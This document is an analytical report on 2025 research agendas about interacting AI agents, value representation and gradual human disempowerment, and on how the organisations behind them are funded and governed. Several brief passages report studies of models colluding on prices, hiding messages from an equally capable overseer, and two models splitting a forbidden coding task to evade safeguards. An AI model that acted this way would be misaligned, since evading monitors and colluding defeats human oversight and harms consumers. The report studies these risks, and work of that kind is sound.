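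Hadfield and Koh describe how AI agents that shop for people could distort prices. The agents' occasional mistakes will cancel out if they are independent and not biased in one direction. But thousands of shoppers may use copies of the same agent, which would all make the same mistake at once. Prices would then no longer reflect what people want, even though no single purchase looked alarming.

The last step, from shared problems to shared remedies, only partly holds. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) offers an almost literal counterpart to taxes. It analyses a principal who cannot control a learning agent directly but can use payments to make the agent take account of its effects on others. Unlike the government in the factory example, this principal does not know the right payment in advance and has to learn it while the agent is also learning.

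Pinter shows why the right rate can be hard to find even for someone who understands the problem. In an economy with a single sector, his model implies that firms install too much AI capacity and that a small coordinated cut would help. With two sectors, a small charge on AI capacity in one of them raises welfare in his numerical example, while the same kind of charge on the other lowers it. If the sectors make software and consumer devices, more AI in the device sector increases the supply of devices, which makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. The agents in software firms then have more reason to do useful work. A charge on AI capacity in the device sector would reduce that benefit. The effect disappears if buyers can easily substitute one good for the other, so a government would also need to know how easily they can.

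Closer supervision has a similar drawback in the model. If every firm spends more on checking its agents, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and the agents again have a reason to divert capacity. Moving money from AI capacity to checking can still help, because it lowers diversion and the risk of disaster without reducing useful production.

The legal remedies may be the most valuable and the hardest to transfer to AI. The worker in the vase example is careful partly because she could lose her job or her savings, and an AI agent has neither. Hadfield and Koh consider two ways to apply the law to agents. The first would require every agent to have a registered human or company that is legally responsible for everything it does. But courts rarely hold people liable for what they could not have foreseen, and agents are useful largely because their owners do not plan every step.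 The second would make agents legal persons, as corporations are, with assets that a court could seize. The threat of losing those assets would deter an agent only if its designers had trained it to care about the loss.

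## Joint research agendas on interacting AI systems and on institutions

If only some economic and legal remedies carry over to AI, researchers have to find out which ones, and people from several fields need a shared list of problems before they can begin. A research agenda is such a list, usually a long paper that sets out open questions and explains why they matter. Three appeared in 2025. The Cooperative AI Foundation published one on interacting AI agents, the Meaning Alignment Institute led one on how AI systems and institutions represent what people value, and Deger Turan of the AI Objectives Institute co-wrote one on whether institutions will keep serving people.

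### What a research agenda does

A research agenda names a problem and sets its scope. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, the paper that led to the Cooperative AI Foundation, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) described a research field as a bet on which conversations will be productive. Biologists, economists and political scientists had long exchanged ideas about cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues wanted AI researchers to join them, which they thought would take a common goal, a shared vocabulary and deliberate contact between communities. They also warned that "Cooperative AI" would become a vague label without a precise scope, so they limited it to AI research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare.

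Researchers who write an agenda also have to persuade readers that its subject is neglected. Dafoe and colleagues pointed out that AI's most famous game victories, at chess, Go and two-player poker, were in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, which makes cooperation impossible. They then counted citations, using keywords to classify papers. About 10 to 15% of machine learning papers' citations on multi-agent subjects went to work on games of pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers. Most of the machine learning citations still went to other work, and Dafoe and colleagues acknowledged that keywords classify papers only roughly.

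Funders can use an agenda's headings as grant categories, so that applicants can say which problem their project addresses. Writing an agenda together also commits people from different places to one description of the field. The 2020 paper had eight authors, and the foundation's 2025 agenda had 44. An agenda's claims are still only as strong as the evidence for them, since its authors choose the examples.

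### How groups of AI agents can fail

The Cooperative AI Foundation published its agenda, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), in February 2025 as its first technical report. Lewis Hammond, the foundation's research director, was the lead author. The report starts from the fact that developers test AI systems one at a time, although the systems will increasingly interact with one another. An agent may serve its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) well and still do harm when it interacts with agents that serve others. The report leaves out risks that would arise in much the same way with a single system, and sorts the remaining failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

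Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to achieve it. Suppose two cars must pull over to let an ambulance through, and each can pull left or right. In the table below, the first number in each cell is car A's payoff and the second is car B's.

| | B pulls left | B pulls right |
|---|---|---|
| **A pulls left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A pulls right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

It doesn't matter which side the drivers use, as long as both use the same one. Researchers tested this with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They trained one copy to pull right, following American practice, and the other to pull left, which they described as the Indian rule. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the extra training. Because the researchers trained the conflict into the models, the result is weak evidence of how often real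 cars would fail. It does show that the models usually could not work around conflicting conventions without a chance to agree on one first.

The authors use "conflict" for failures in mixed-motive settings, where the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. They define it broadly, as any outcome that leaves room to make one party better off without making another worse off. The term therefore covers overfishing as well as war. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, with these payoffs in the 2020 paper:

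| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **A defects** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A gains 0.5 by defecting, and the same is true for B. So both defect and get 0, although each could have had 1 if both had cooperated. An AI assistant could create a small dilemma of this kind by reserving a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. If everyone's assistant did this, nobody could get a table.

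Hammond and colleagues also cite a 2024 test in which 15 language models managed a shared fishery, a shared pasture and industrial pollution. The best models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Newer models will not necessarily do better. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating, but conflict and collusion may get worse as systems become more capable, because they stem from the agents' own incentives.

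Collusion is cooperation that people do not want. Suppose two petrol stations serve ten drivers, each willing to pay up to €10 above the station's cost for a tank of fuel. Each station can charge either €4 or €6 above cost. All the drivers go to the cheaper station, or split evenly if the prices are equal. The third number in each cell is the drivers' total saving compared with the most they would have paid.

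| | B adds €4 | B adds €6 |
|---|---|---|
| **A adds €4** | 20, 20, 60 | 40, 0, 60 |
| **A adds €6** | 0, 40, 60 | 30, 30, 40 |

The stations face the Prisoner's Dilemma again. Each does better by undercutting the other, so each earns €20 when both could have earned €30. If they learn to cooperate, however, the drivers lose €20 between them. The agents' own payoffs therefore cannot show whether cooperation solves a problem or causes one. Somebody has to decide whose losses count, which is the same difficulty Eckersley's critics raised about markets.

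German petrol stations began widely adopting adaptive pricing software in 2017. A study cited by Hammond and colleagues found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two stations, and by 9% across all markets with competition. The researchers inferred collusion from the margins but did not observe an agreement. Their finding is consistent with the experiment in which copies of GPT-4o gradually raised their prices to the monopoly level.

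Collusion also matters for AI safety because developers hope to use some AI systems to check others, which won't work if the checker colludes with the system it is checking. In another study in the report, GPT-4 passed a hidden message to a second model without being detected by an equally capable overseer in 26% of attempts, while the much older GPT-2 could not do it.

### Seven risk factors and a change of approach

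The agenda also lists seven conditions that make such failures more likely, largely regardless of what the agents want.

| Risk factor | How it causes trouble | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others need to know | A buyer cannot trust a seller's account of a used car |
| Network effects | A small change in one agent or connection affects the whole group | Agents pass a falsehood from one to the next |
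| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours harmful traits | A model picks up vengefulness from human writing |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops | The 2010 "flash crash" in US share prices |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or can make believable threats | The Soviet "Dead Hand" nuclear system |
| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that no member has | A termite colony builds a mound |
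| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents create new methods and targets of attack | Two AI models divide up a forbidden task |

The Soviet Union built Dead Hand to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack had incapacitated its leaders. The threat was believable because people would have had little chance to call off the launch, but for the same reason a false alarm could have been catastrophic. AI agents that automatically carry out conditional promises would pose a similar dilemma, because they could help with incomplete contracts but could also make extortion more effective. The paper favours some remedies that don't give agents the power to commit themselves in this way, such as identifiers that let an agent build up a reputation.

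The evidence is better for some of the seven than for others. On security, the paper describes a study that combined Claude 3 Opus, a capable model with strict safeguards, with a weaker model whose safeguards the researchers had disabled. Each model alone succeeded in producing vulnerable code less than 3% of the time. When the researchers gave the difficult but innocent tasks to the first model and the harmful ones to the second, the pair succeeded 43% of the time, a risk that testing either model alone would have missed. The section on emergent agency has no case study, and the paper calls the discussion speculative. It says that, as of early 2025, no group of advanced AI agents was known to have developed goals of its own.

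Dafoe and colleagues organised the 2020 agenda around four things that agents need in order to cooperate: understanding of one another, communication, commitments and institutions. The 2025 agenda is organised around what can go wrong, and so gives collusion a much larger place than the 2020 agenda, which treated it mainly as a possible downside of research on cooperation. The newer agenda also draws on computer security and the study of complex systems, and considers who should be liable when no single agent caused a harm. By its own account, it takes a mainly technical perspective because of its authors' expertise. It raises many questions for economists and lawyers but develops fewer answers.

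### Why preferences and written values may be too thin

Researchers in Cooperative AI usually take the goals of an agent's principal as given. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (December 2025), Edelman, Tan and colleagues argue that those goals often get lost between people and the institutions meant to serve them. The "stack" is the set of layers from individual users through AI systems and companies up to markets and governments, and the paper aims to align all of them with what people value at the same time. Edelman and colleagues want to change the information about values that reaches those who govern, whereas Korinek and Balwit left disputed values largely to governance.

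Economists and AI developers usually represent what people want as preferences, rankings of options that they infer from choices or ratings. Edelman and colleagues object that a ranking records what someone chose but not why. A woman who puts her career ahead of her relationships looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or is giving in to social pressure. Economists have tried to correct for this, for example by excluding choices that people make because of an addiction. Edelman and colleagues reply that deciding which choices to exclude requires a view about what is good for people, which the rankings do not contain.

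Rankings also leave out the arguments behind them. If one group ranks free speech first and another ranks protection from harmful speech first, they seem to differ only in taste, although each side has reasons that the other could answer. Likewise, a society that rejects slavery after accepting it appears only to have changed its preferences.

Many AI developers have turned instead to written values, such as a principle that a model should be helpful. Suppose a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving them would help her pass, refusing would help her learn, and explaining the concepts might do some of both. The word "helpful" doesn't determine which to choose, so a model may decide differently each time. Written values can also be slogans. Someone who writes "Family Values" may be declaring a political loyalty or expressing a considered view about child welfare. This criticism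 is strongest against short lists of principles. A long document with reasons and worked examples is still text, but it supplies some of what critics say is missing.

### What a thick model of value adds

A thick model of value is a representation of what people care about that includes reasons and context, not only choices or ratings. The term comes from philosophy and anthropology, where a "thick" description of an act includes its meaning to the people involved. Edelman and colleagues compare such a model to a grammar, which limits how people can form sentences without telling them what to say. They describe four ways to decide whether something qualifies as a value or a norm:

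- **Subject or format:** a value must be part of living well and not merely a means to something else. "Acquiring wealth" would fail this test.
- **Connection to practice:** a norm must be one that a community accepts or that came from a legitimate process. A passing trend would fail.
- **Fitness:** a value must hold up across many people and situations, as honesty tends to, or a norm must be one that people could justify to each other.
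- **Improvement:** a new value must correct or extend an older one. When honesty and tact conflict, for example, respect for the other person may explain when each should come first.

The paper proposes five uses. A personal assistant would find out what its user means by healthy living, which might have more to do with enjoying exercise than with better test results. An AI moderator would learn to distinguish a slur from a minority's reclaimed use of the word. AI negotiators would commit to values, which cover more situations than a list of terms can. The other two concern institutions. Companies would earn money according to how much they benefited their users, and AI representatives would respond on citizens' behalf when AI-driven projects moved too fast for ordinary democratic procedures.

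These are mostly proposals. The paper's own comparison of the three approaches describes thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. The main worked example is the moral graph, a method that members of the Meaning Alignment Institute tested on a sample of Americans.

### From one person's value to a payment rule

The authors' example of a value that gets lost is meaningful connection. A woman might join a social network to stay close to her friends. The system that recommends posts can observe what she clicks and how long she stays, so it uses engagement as a proxy for what she wants. The company counts her as a daily active user, and investors see quarterly revenue. Because each layer passes a proxy to the next, the final figures do not show whether she is closer to her friends or just scrolling late at night.

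Under the proposal, an AI system would first ask her what she means by connection. She might mention conversations in which friends can admit to a bad week. An AI-run intermediary would then negotiate a contract with the company on behalf of thousands of users like her. It would pay the company according to its measured contribution to their lives, judged by the values they had expressed. Another suggestion in the proposal is that governments could use similar assessments to tax harmful products more heavily.

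The proposal's weak point is measurement. A score for meaningful connection is another proxy and is open to Goodhart's law, because a company that earns money from the score has a reason to encourage users to report closeness they don't feel. The paper leaves open how to measure such benefits at a reasonable cost, how to prevent manipulation, and who should bear the risk when benefits take years to appear. Scoring connection would still improve on counting clicks if the score were harder to fake than engagement, but nobody has shown that it would be.

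Deciding which values count is also a political problem. A rule that excludes "acquiring wealth" excludes something a person may sincerely say she values. The paper's answer is to restrict the form of values and leave the content to individuals and communities. It adds that no method is neutral, since even a survey of preferences depends on someone's choice of questions. That is convincing, but it does not make the paper's own filter neutral. Applying the filter can mean telling someone that what she cares about is only a means to something else, which applying a grammar never does. The four tests may also give different answers, and somebody would have to choose between them.

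It is equally unclear how anyone would check that a model had captured a person's values correctly. Edelman and colleagues argue that explicit structure would help because people could inspect and contest it, whereas nobody can prove how a system will interpret a loose principle. But people can inspect a record of values without knowing whether it is accurate or whether the AI system acts on it. The moral graph also relies on interviews in which participants describe their values to a language model in ordinary language, so the problem of interpretation remains. Edelman and colleagues also ask how to tell moral assistance from subtle manipulation, and how to detect an AI negotiator that only pretends to hold principles.

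### Whether institutions serve people because they need them

Contracts and taxes of this kind will only work if companies and governments still have a reason to care what people want. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025, argue that AI could remove much of that reason without any sudden takeover. Their argument has six premises:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
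2. People keep these systems aligned deliberately, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because the systems depend on human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
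6. If they drift far enough together, people will lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and may eventually be unable to meet their basic needs.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Firms therefore need people both to make things and to buy them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits how much damage it can do to them. If AI systems did the work, staffed the police and spread the ideas, these limits would weaken.

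Kulveit and colleagues admit that the effect of this dependence is hard to recognise because nobody has seen a society without it. Their closest evidence comes from rentier states, which get most of their revenue from sources such as oil and so depend less on taxing their citizens. Their governments are often less accountable to the people. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can outlast the dependence that helped to create them. The comparison with rentier states makes the danger plausible but does not show that it is the normal outcome. Norway is only a partial test, because it still needs human workers and police.

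The authors answer several objections. One is that new technology has usually made people better off. The authors reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, so people could move to others, whereas AI may compete with people at nearly all mental work. Another objection is that people would notice the process and stop it. The authors think competition would make it hard to stop, because a firm or country that kept people in charge could lose to one that didn't.

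The paper also argues against relying on dividends or a basic income. It cites the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. A basic income would also make citizens depend on the state just as the state stopped depending on them, which would move the problem from the economy to politics. This argument is stronger against relying on income alone than against redistribution in general, since people without an income would have even less influence.

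*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a published critique, argues that this and similar scenarios assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. The assumption matters because the third premise requires AI to replace people almost everywhere. If progress stopped while governments still needed human soldiers and firms still needed human customers, people would keep some of their influence. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that their argument does not require a sudden leap in ability, but it does require continued small improvements.

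Other researchers have adopted the idea. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart in which AI spreads through the economy, displaces people from paid work and leaves them unable to afford necessities. Risk managers can use a flowchart more easily than a long argument, but this one covers mainly the economic part of the original argument, in which people could also lose influence over culture and the state even while they remained rich.

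Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment. They suggest measuring AI's share of economic output and of major corporate decisions, limiting what AI systems may own or decide, and building AI delegates that represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more a limit reduces profit, the stronger the incentive to evade it. The longer-term task, which they call "ecosystem alignment", is close to what Edelman and colleagues later proposed. David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto co-wrote both papers.

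### What the author lists show

The table counts the author affiliations in each paper, as a rough measure of how far the agendas connect companies with universities. Some authors appear in two columns because they list two kinds of employer.

| Agenda | Authors | AI company | University or research institute | Non-profit | Other or none listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI, 2020 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
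| Multi-agent risks, 2025 | 44 | 9 | 29 | 8 | 4 |
| Full-stack alignment, 2025 | 32 | 1 | 23 | 3 | 5 |
| Gradual disempowerment, 2025 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The multi-agent report has the widest mix of authors, but those from companies mostly had limited roles. It groups authors by how much they contributed, and five of the nine from Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic were advisers. A sixth, Akbir Khan, lists Anthropic as his affiliation but did most of his work on the report while at the Cooperative AI Foundation. That leaves three major contributors with company posts, one of whom, Jakob Foerster, also worked at Oxford.

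Midjourney, which makes image-generation software, is the only company among the affiliations listed in the full-stack paper. The paper's eight core contributors came from the Meaning Alignment Institute and universities. The list may understate company involvement because authors choose which affiliations to give. For example, Iason Gabriel lists no affiliation in the full-stack paper but appears under Google DeepMind in the multi-agent report. Foerster lists Meta in the report but only Oxford in the paper.

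Co-authorship shows that people from different employers were willing to sign a common description of a problem. It does not show that they agreed with all of it, and the multi-agent report states that its authors and their employers do not necessarily endorse all its claims. Co-authorship also does not show that companies shared anything outsiders could not already get. The driving experiment, for example, used OpenAI models available to paying customers.

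The lists also cannot show that a bridging organisation brought the authors together. Seven people appear on two of the three 2025 agendas, and some of them may have worked together without one. The full-stack paper's acknowledgements are better evidence of joint work, because they trace significant parts of the text to a workshop at Oxford in March 2025. They are evidence of a working link between the institute and academics, but provide little evidence about AI companies.

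## Who pays and who decides, from accounts, grant records and boards

A funder can influence which questions an organisation asks, and a small non-profit may have to close if its main funder stops giving. Financial records therefore help to show how independent the bridging organisations are. These organisations and a UK government programme for alignment research illustrate four ways of paying for the workshops and salaries behind a joint agenda.

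| Source of money | Main example | Scale | Who decides how to spend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One main donor | Cooperative AI Foundation | £2.4 million income in 2024 | Trustees, for larger grants |
| Several philanthropic grants | AI Objectives Institute | $312,000 to $538,000 per grant | The institute, once assessors and donors have approved a grant |
| Companies and foundations | Partnership on AI | $9.0 million revenue in 2024 | Staff, under a board split between companies and non-profits |
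| Pool led by a government | Alignment Project | £27 million in total | Expert reviewers and a moderation board |

### One main donor

The Cooperative AI Foundation receives nearly all its money from one philanthropic funder, Macroscopic Ventures, and gives much of it away. According to its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024*, the foundation had an income of £2,368,177 that year and spent £1,731,887. Macroscopic Ventures provided $3.0 million in 2024 (roughly £2.35 million at the year's average exchange rate) as part of a four-year commitment of $11.4 million.

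The money is unrestricted, so the trustees can spend it on anything within the charity's purposes. The donor's main power is deciding whether to renew. The foundation has reserves of £2,720,897, far above its own minimum of about £150,000, which covers three months of general operating costs. If Macroscopic Ventures stopped giving, the reserves would last about 19 months at the 2024 rate of spending. The trustees would have time to look for another donor, but they might struggle to find one willing to give $3 million a year.

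The foundation spent £1,028,238 on grants in 2024, down from £1,811,577 in 2023. About two thirds of the grant money went to the universities of Michigan, Washington and Harvard, and £278,142 went to PhD fellowships. The foundation spent another £249,931 on events and £381,545 on its staff, which averaged six people.

A grantmaking committee that includes outside advisers recommends which applications to accept. The trustees decide on grants above £50,000, and the managing director and research director decide on smaller ones. The trustees must also approve other spending above £200,000.

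The foundation received just over 350 applications to its new grant programme in 2024 and funded three, for a total of £657,000. It asked two other applicants to revise their proposals. With so few grants, most of the money must have needed the trustees' approval. A success rate below 1% wastes a lot of researchers' time. For 2025 the foundation made its guidelines more specific and planned to ask only the best applicants for a full proposal.

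The trustees therefore have a lot of influence over which research gets funded. Neither the accounts nor the Charity Commission's *Trustees Cooperative AI Foundation* page lists their employers, but most of the trustees are well known.

| Trustee | Employer or background | Time on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Gillian Hadfield | Johns Hopkins University | Since June 2021, chair since May 2025 |
| Allan Dafoe | Google DeepMind | Since June 2021, chair until May 2025 |
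| Eric Horvitz | Microsoft | Since June 2021 |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic (chief executive) | Until March 2025 |
| R. Donnelly | Not given in the accounts | Until June 2025 |
| Audrey Tang | Former digital minister of Taiwan | Since May 2025 |
| Jesse Clifton | Research on conflict between AI systems | Since June 2025 |

Thore Graepel appears in neither document, so if he is on the board, he must have joined after the trustees approved the accounts in July 2025.

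Three of the five trustees worked for AI developers throughout 2024, and two of the five did after the changes of 2025. AI companies gave the foundation little or no money in 2024, but their employees held a majority on the board that approved its largest grants, a connection that a list of donors would not reveal. The companies did not necessarily steer the grants, since the trustees are unpaid volunteers with their own research interests and most of the money went to universities. But a trustee who works for an AI company might be slow to support a study that could embarrass her employer, and the accounts would not record that reluctance.

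### Several grants, mostly from one person

The AI Objectives Institute has raised its money in separate grants, and most of those on public record came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund collects applications and organises their assessment, and donors then decide what to give. Its main donor is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype and invested early in Anthropic. The fund also lists the Meaning Alignment Institute and the Collective Intelligence Project as recipients.

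| Year | AI Objectives Institute | Meaning Alignment Institute | Collective Intelligence Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $485,000 | – | – |
| 2022 | – | – | – |
| 2023 | $492,000 | – | $300,000 |
| 2024 | $538,000 | $145,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 2025 | – | $149,000 | – |
| 2026 | $312,000 | $157,000 | – |
| Total | $1,827,000 | $451,000 | $1,300,000 |

Tallinn was the source of every grant in the table, almost $3.6 million in total, so three organisations that look separate have relied on the same donor. The AI Objectives Institute's other large grant on record was $500,000 in October 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants were for general support, while the Future of Life Institute's grant was tied to two projects, Talk to the City and Moral Mirror, according to its notice, *Ai Objectives Institute*.

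The five grants to the AI Objectives Institute total about $2.3 million, less than Macroscopic Ventures gave the Cooperative AI Foundation in 2024 alone. The institute received nothing from the fund in 2025, and its 2026 grant was 42% smaller than its 2024 grant. The list does not include rejected applications, so it is unclear whether the institute applied in 2025. Such irregular income makes it hard to offer an economist a permanent job. The Meaning Alignment Institute's grants have been steadier, but $150,000 a year would pay for only one or two researchers in the United States.

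The AI Objectives Institute and the Meaning Alignment Institute depend on the fund much more than it depends on them. Their grants were about 0.7% of the $63.64 million it expected to distribute in its main round for 2026. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also gave to many of the other organisations in the round, but not to these two.

Tallinn has also paid for work by people who disagree with these organisations. In 2024 he gave $200,000 without conditions to Zvi Mowshowitz, who had accused the AI Objectives Institute of having a political agenda. The fund's 2026 list also includes more than $1.3 million from Tallinn and Moskovitz for the research group of Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*. A donor who supports both an institute and its critic is probably not buying agreement. But Tallinn has funded many of the groups that warn that AI could weaken the institutions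 people depend on, which is useful to know when reading their warnings.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses

The fund calls its method the S-Process, short for "simulation process". In its announcement for the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) described how it worked:

1. The fund recruits a panel of assessors, called recommenders. That round had six.
2. For each applicant, every recommender estimates how much good an extra dollar would do, depending on how much the applicant has already received. Economists call this a marginal value function.
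3. Donors say how much they want to rely on each recommender.
4. Software gives the recommenders turns at allocating money. On each turn, the money goes to the applicant for whom that recommender thinks the next dollars would do most good.
5. The recommenders discuss the results, vote on which applicants to talk about next, and change their estimates until their last meeting ends.
6. The donors make final adjustments.

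A simplified example shows why taking turns matters. Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, each have $100,000 to allocate in slices of $50,000. Three applicants, working on markets, cybersecurity and training courses, want $100,000 each. The recommenders score each slice by how much good it would do.

| Applicant | Ana's scores for the two slices | Ben's scores for the two slices | Grant if they take turns | Grant if the panel averages the scores |
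|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markets | 10, 8 | 0, 0 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Courses | 6, 5 | 6, 5 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Cybersecurity | 0, 0 | 10, 8 | $100,000 | $50,000 |

When they take turns, Ana gives both her slices to markets and Ben gives both of his to cybersecurity. A panel that averaged their scores would fund the courses in full, because both recommenders like them fairly well, and split the rest between markets and cybersecurity. The fund chose its method to favour applicants that at least one recommender is excited about, and it warns that the results do not represent the panel's average opinion.

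This suits an organisation like the AI Objectives Institute. Many AI safety researchers may see little point in studying markets, and many economists little point in studying AI safety, so a project that joins them could get a low average score, but it needs only one enthusiast on the panel. The panel's membership changes regularly, though, so an applicant can lose its enthusiast even if its work hasn't got worse. That could explain some of the institute's uneven income, but a donor's change of mind or a missed deadline would look the same on the list.

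The process's recommendations are advice, and donors can make grants it did not endorse and talk privately with recommenders at any time. In the 2023 round, the process recommended $223,000 for a research group at MIT, but Tallinn had already decided to give the group $1 million. The Collective Intelligence Project's two grants in 2024, of $500,000 each, came through a separate "initiative committee".

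### Fiscal sponsors

The fund's list has a column for the "receiving charity", which is often not the organisation that does the work. American donors usually get a tax deduction only for gifts to a registered charity, and a new group may need many months to become one. In the meantime it can use a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives donations for the group's project, keeps a share as a fee, pays the project's bills and takes legal responsibility for how the project uses the money.

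The AI Objectives Institute first received grants through sponsors. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports research on emerging technologies, received the 2021 grant on its behalf, and the Goodly Institute received the one for early 2023. By the 2024 round, the AI Objectives Institute was collecting the money itself, which fits with the ruling on its tax-exempt status that September. In 2026 the Meaning Alignment Institute still used the Hack Foundation as its sponsor, which also runs a network of coding clubs for teenagers.

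An organisation with charitable status may also receive grants through another charity. The Collective Intelligence Project received one of its two 2024 grants directly and the other, for a project on global representation, through RadicalxChange, a non-profit that works on new forms of voting and ownership.

Sponsorship lets a small group start work without first hiring an accountant and a lawyer. It also makes the group's finances harder to follow, because they usually appear only as part of the sponsor's much larger accounts. The public can see what the Meaning Alignment Institute received from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but not its whole budget. A sponsor also has some power over the project, even if it has no interest in the research, because it can refuse spending that it considers risky or outside its own purposes.

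### Company money at the Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI is much larger than these groups. According to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, it received $9,023,889 in 2024, spent $8,372,133 and had 28 employees. It spent $637,513 on office rent, utilities and cleaning, more than the Cooperative AI Foundation paid all its staff. Contributions rose by 43% from the year before, when the Partnership spent about $1.5 million more than it received. Its net assets at the end of 2024 would cover about ten months of spending.

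Companies and philanthropic foundations fund the Partnership on AI. Its *Transparency and Governance* page says that the founding companies and Apple provided the original multi-year grants, and that each for-profit partner makes an annual contribution. An older version of its website listed six philanthropic funders, including the Ford, Knight, Sloan and MacArthur foundations. MacArthur awarded it $800,000 in 2020 for two and a half years. In May 2026, the Partnership on AI (2026) announced $500,000 from Humanity AI, a joint fund set up by philanthropic donors.

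American charities do not have to publish their donors' names, but their tax returns include a calculation that shows how concentrated the giving is. To qualify as a public charity in the usual way, an organisation must get at least a third of its support from a broad base. The test covers five years and counts each donor's giving only up to 2% of the organisation's total support, with exceptions for governments and publicly supported charities. The Partnership's total support from 2020 to 2024 was $35,043,668, so the limit was about $701,000 per donor.

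The amounts above that limit came to $14,988,559, or 45% of all contributions over the five years. The large donors' full share must have been higher, because that figure excludes the first $701,000 from each of them. The Partnership still passed the test comfortably, with 52% of its support counting as public. The calculation does not separate companies from foundations, so it cannot show how much of the Partnership's budget depends on AI developers.

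The Partnership has two main safeguards against company influence. It treats its primary corporate funding as general operating support, so that a company cannot pay for a particular study or conclusion. Its bylaws also require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profit organisations. Google and DeepMind take turns filling one seat. The board approves the overall strategy, but directors do not decide the substance or results of individual projects.

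The directors on the 2024 tax return included Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, Francesca Rossi of IBM, Joelle Pineau, then at Meta, and Rohit Prasad, then at Amazon. They also included Lori McGlinchey, who has worked for the Ford Foundation, one of the Partnership's philanthropic funders. Because a non-profit director may also come from a funder, equal numbers of company and non-profit directors do not mean that half the board is independent of funders.

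The rule on general support prevents a company from commissioning a favourable report, which is the crudest kind of influence, but a company that dislikes the Partnership on AI's work can still leave and stop paying. The Partnership's older *Frequently Asked Questions* called the company contributions membership dues, a more natural name for a payment that comes with joining.

Foundations can attach stricter conditions than companies. According to the Partnership on AI's *Our Funding*, some funders pay for specific projects with agreed outputs, so a foundation could shape a project's design more directly than Microsoft could. That influence seems less worrying for a study of AI companies, because foundations rarely sell AI products, but the funder still has a say in which questions the staff pursue.

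Disclosing who funded a study helps readers judge its result more than a general promise of independence does. For one study, the Partnership on AI's *Funding Disclosure* stated that the Partnership had paid all the costs and that Apple was one of its contributors.

### OpenAI's grants for democratic inputs

A company can also run its own grant programme. In May 2023 OpenAI announced "Democratic Inputs to AI", with ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in how the public could help decide what rules AI systems should follow. The founders of the Meaning Alignment Institute won one of the grants for the work that led to the moral graph.

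This arrangement gave OpenAI more control than a contribution to the Partnership on AI would have. OpenAI chose the subject, the winners and the size of the grants. It could use whichever results it liked, and it had not committed to letting the public's answers decide how its models behaved. The chance that a leading developer would use their work attracted the grantees, and it gave them a reason to propose something OpenAI would find practical, such as a method for writing guidelines, rather than something it would resist, such as a public veto over the release of a model.

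The programme was still useful because it funded research that few others were funding. A grant of $100,000 was about two thirds of what the Meaning Alignment Institute later received in a year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Because OpenAI funded ten teams with different methods, it was also less likely to be paying for a conclusion it had already reached.

### A pool led by a government

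The Alignment Project, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, combines public, philanthropic and company money. It launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million, and new contributors later raised the total to £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The first partners included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and the Canadian AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and several times what it had offered through Democratic Inputs to AI.

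The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed each application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the ability of the team. They shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then examined the full proposals, and 60 succeeded, or about 7% of all applications. The success rate in the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2024 programme was less than 1%, though the two programmes attracted different applicants.

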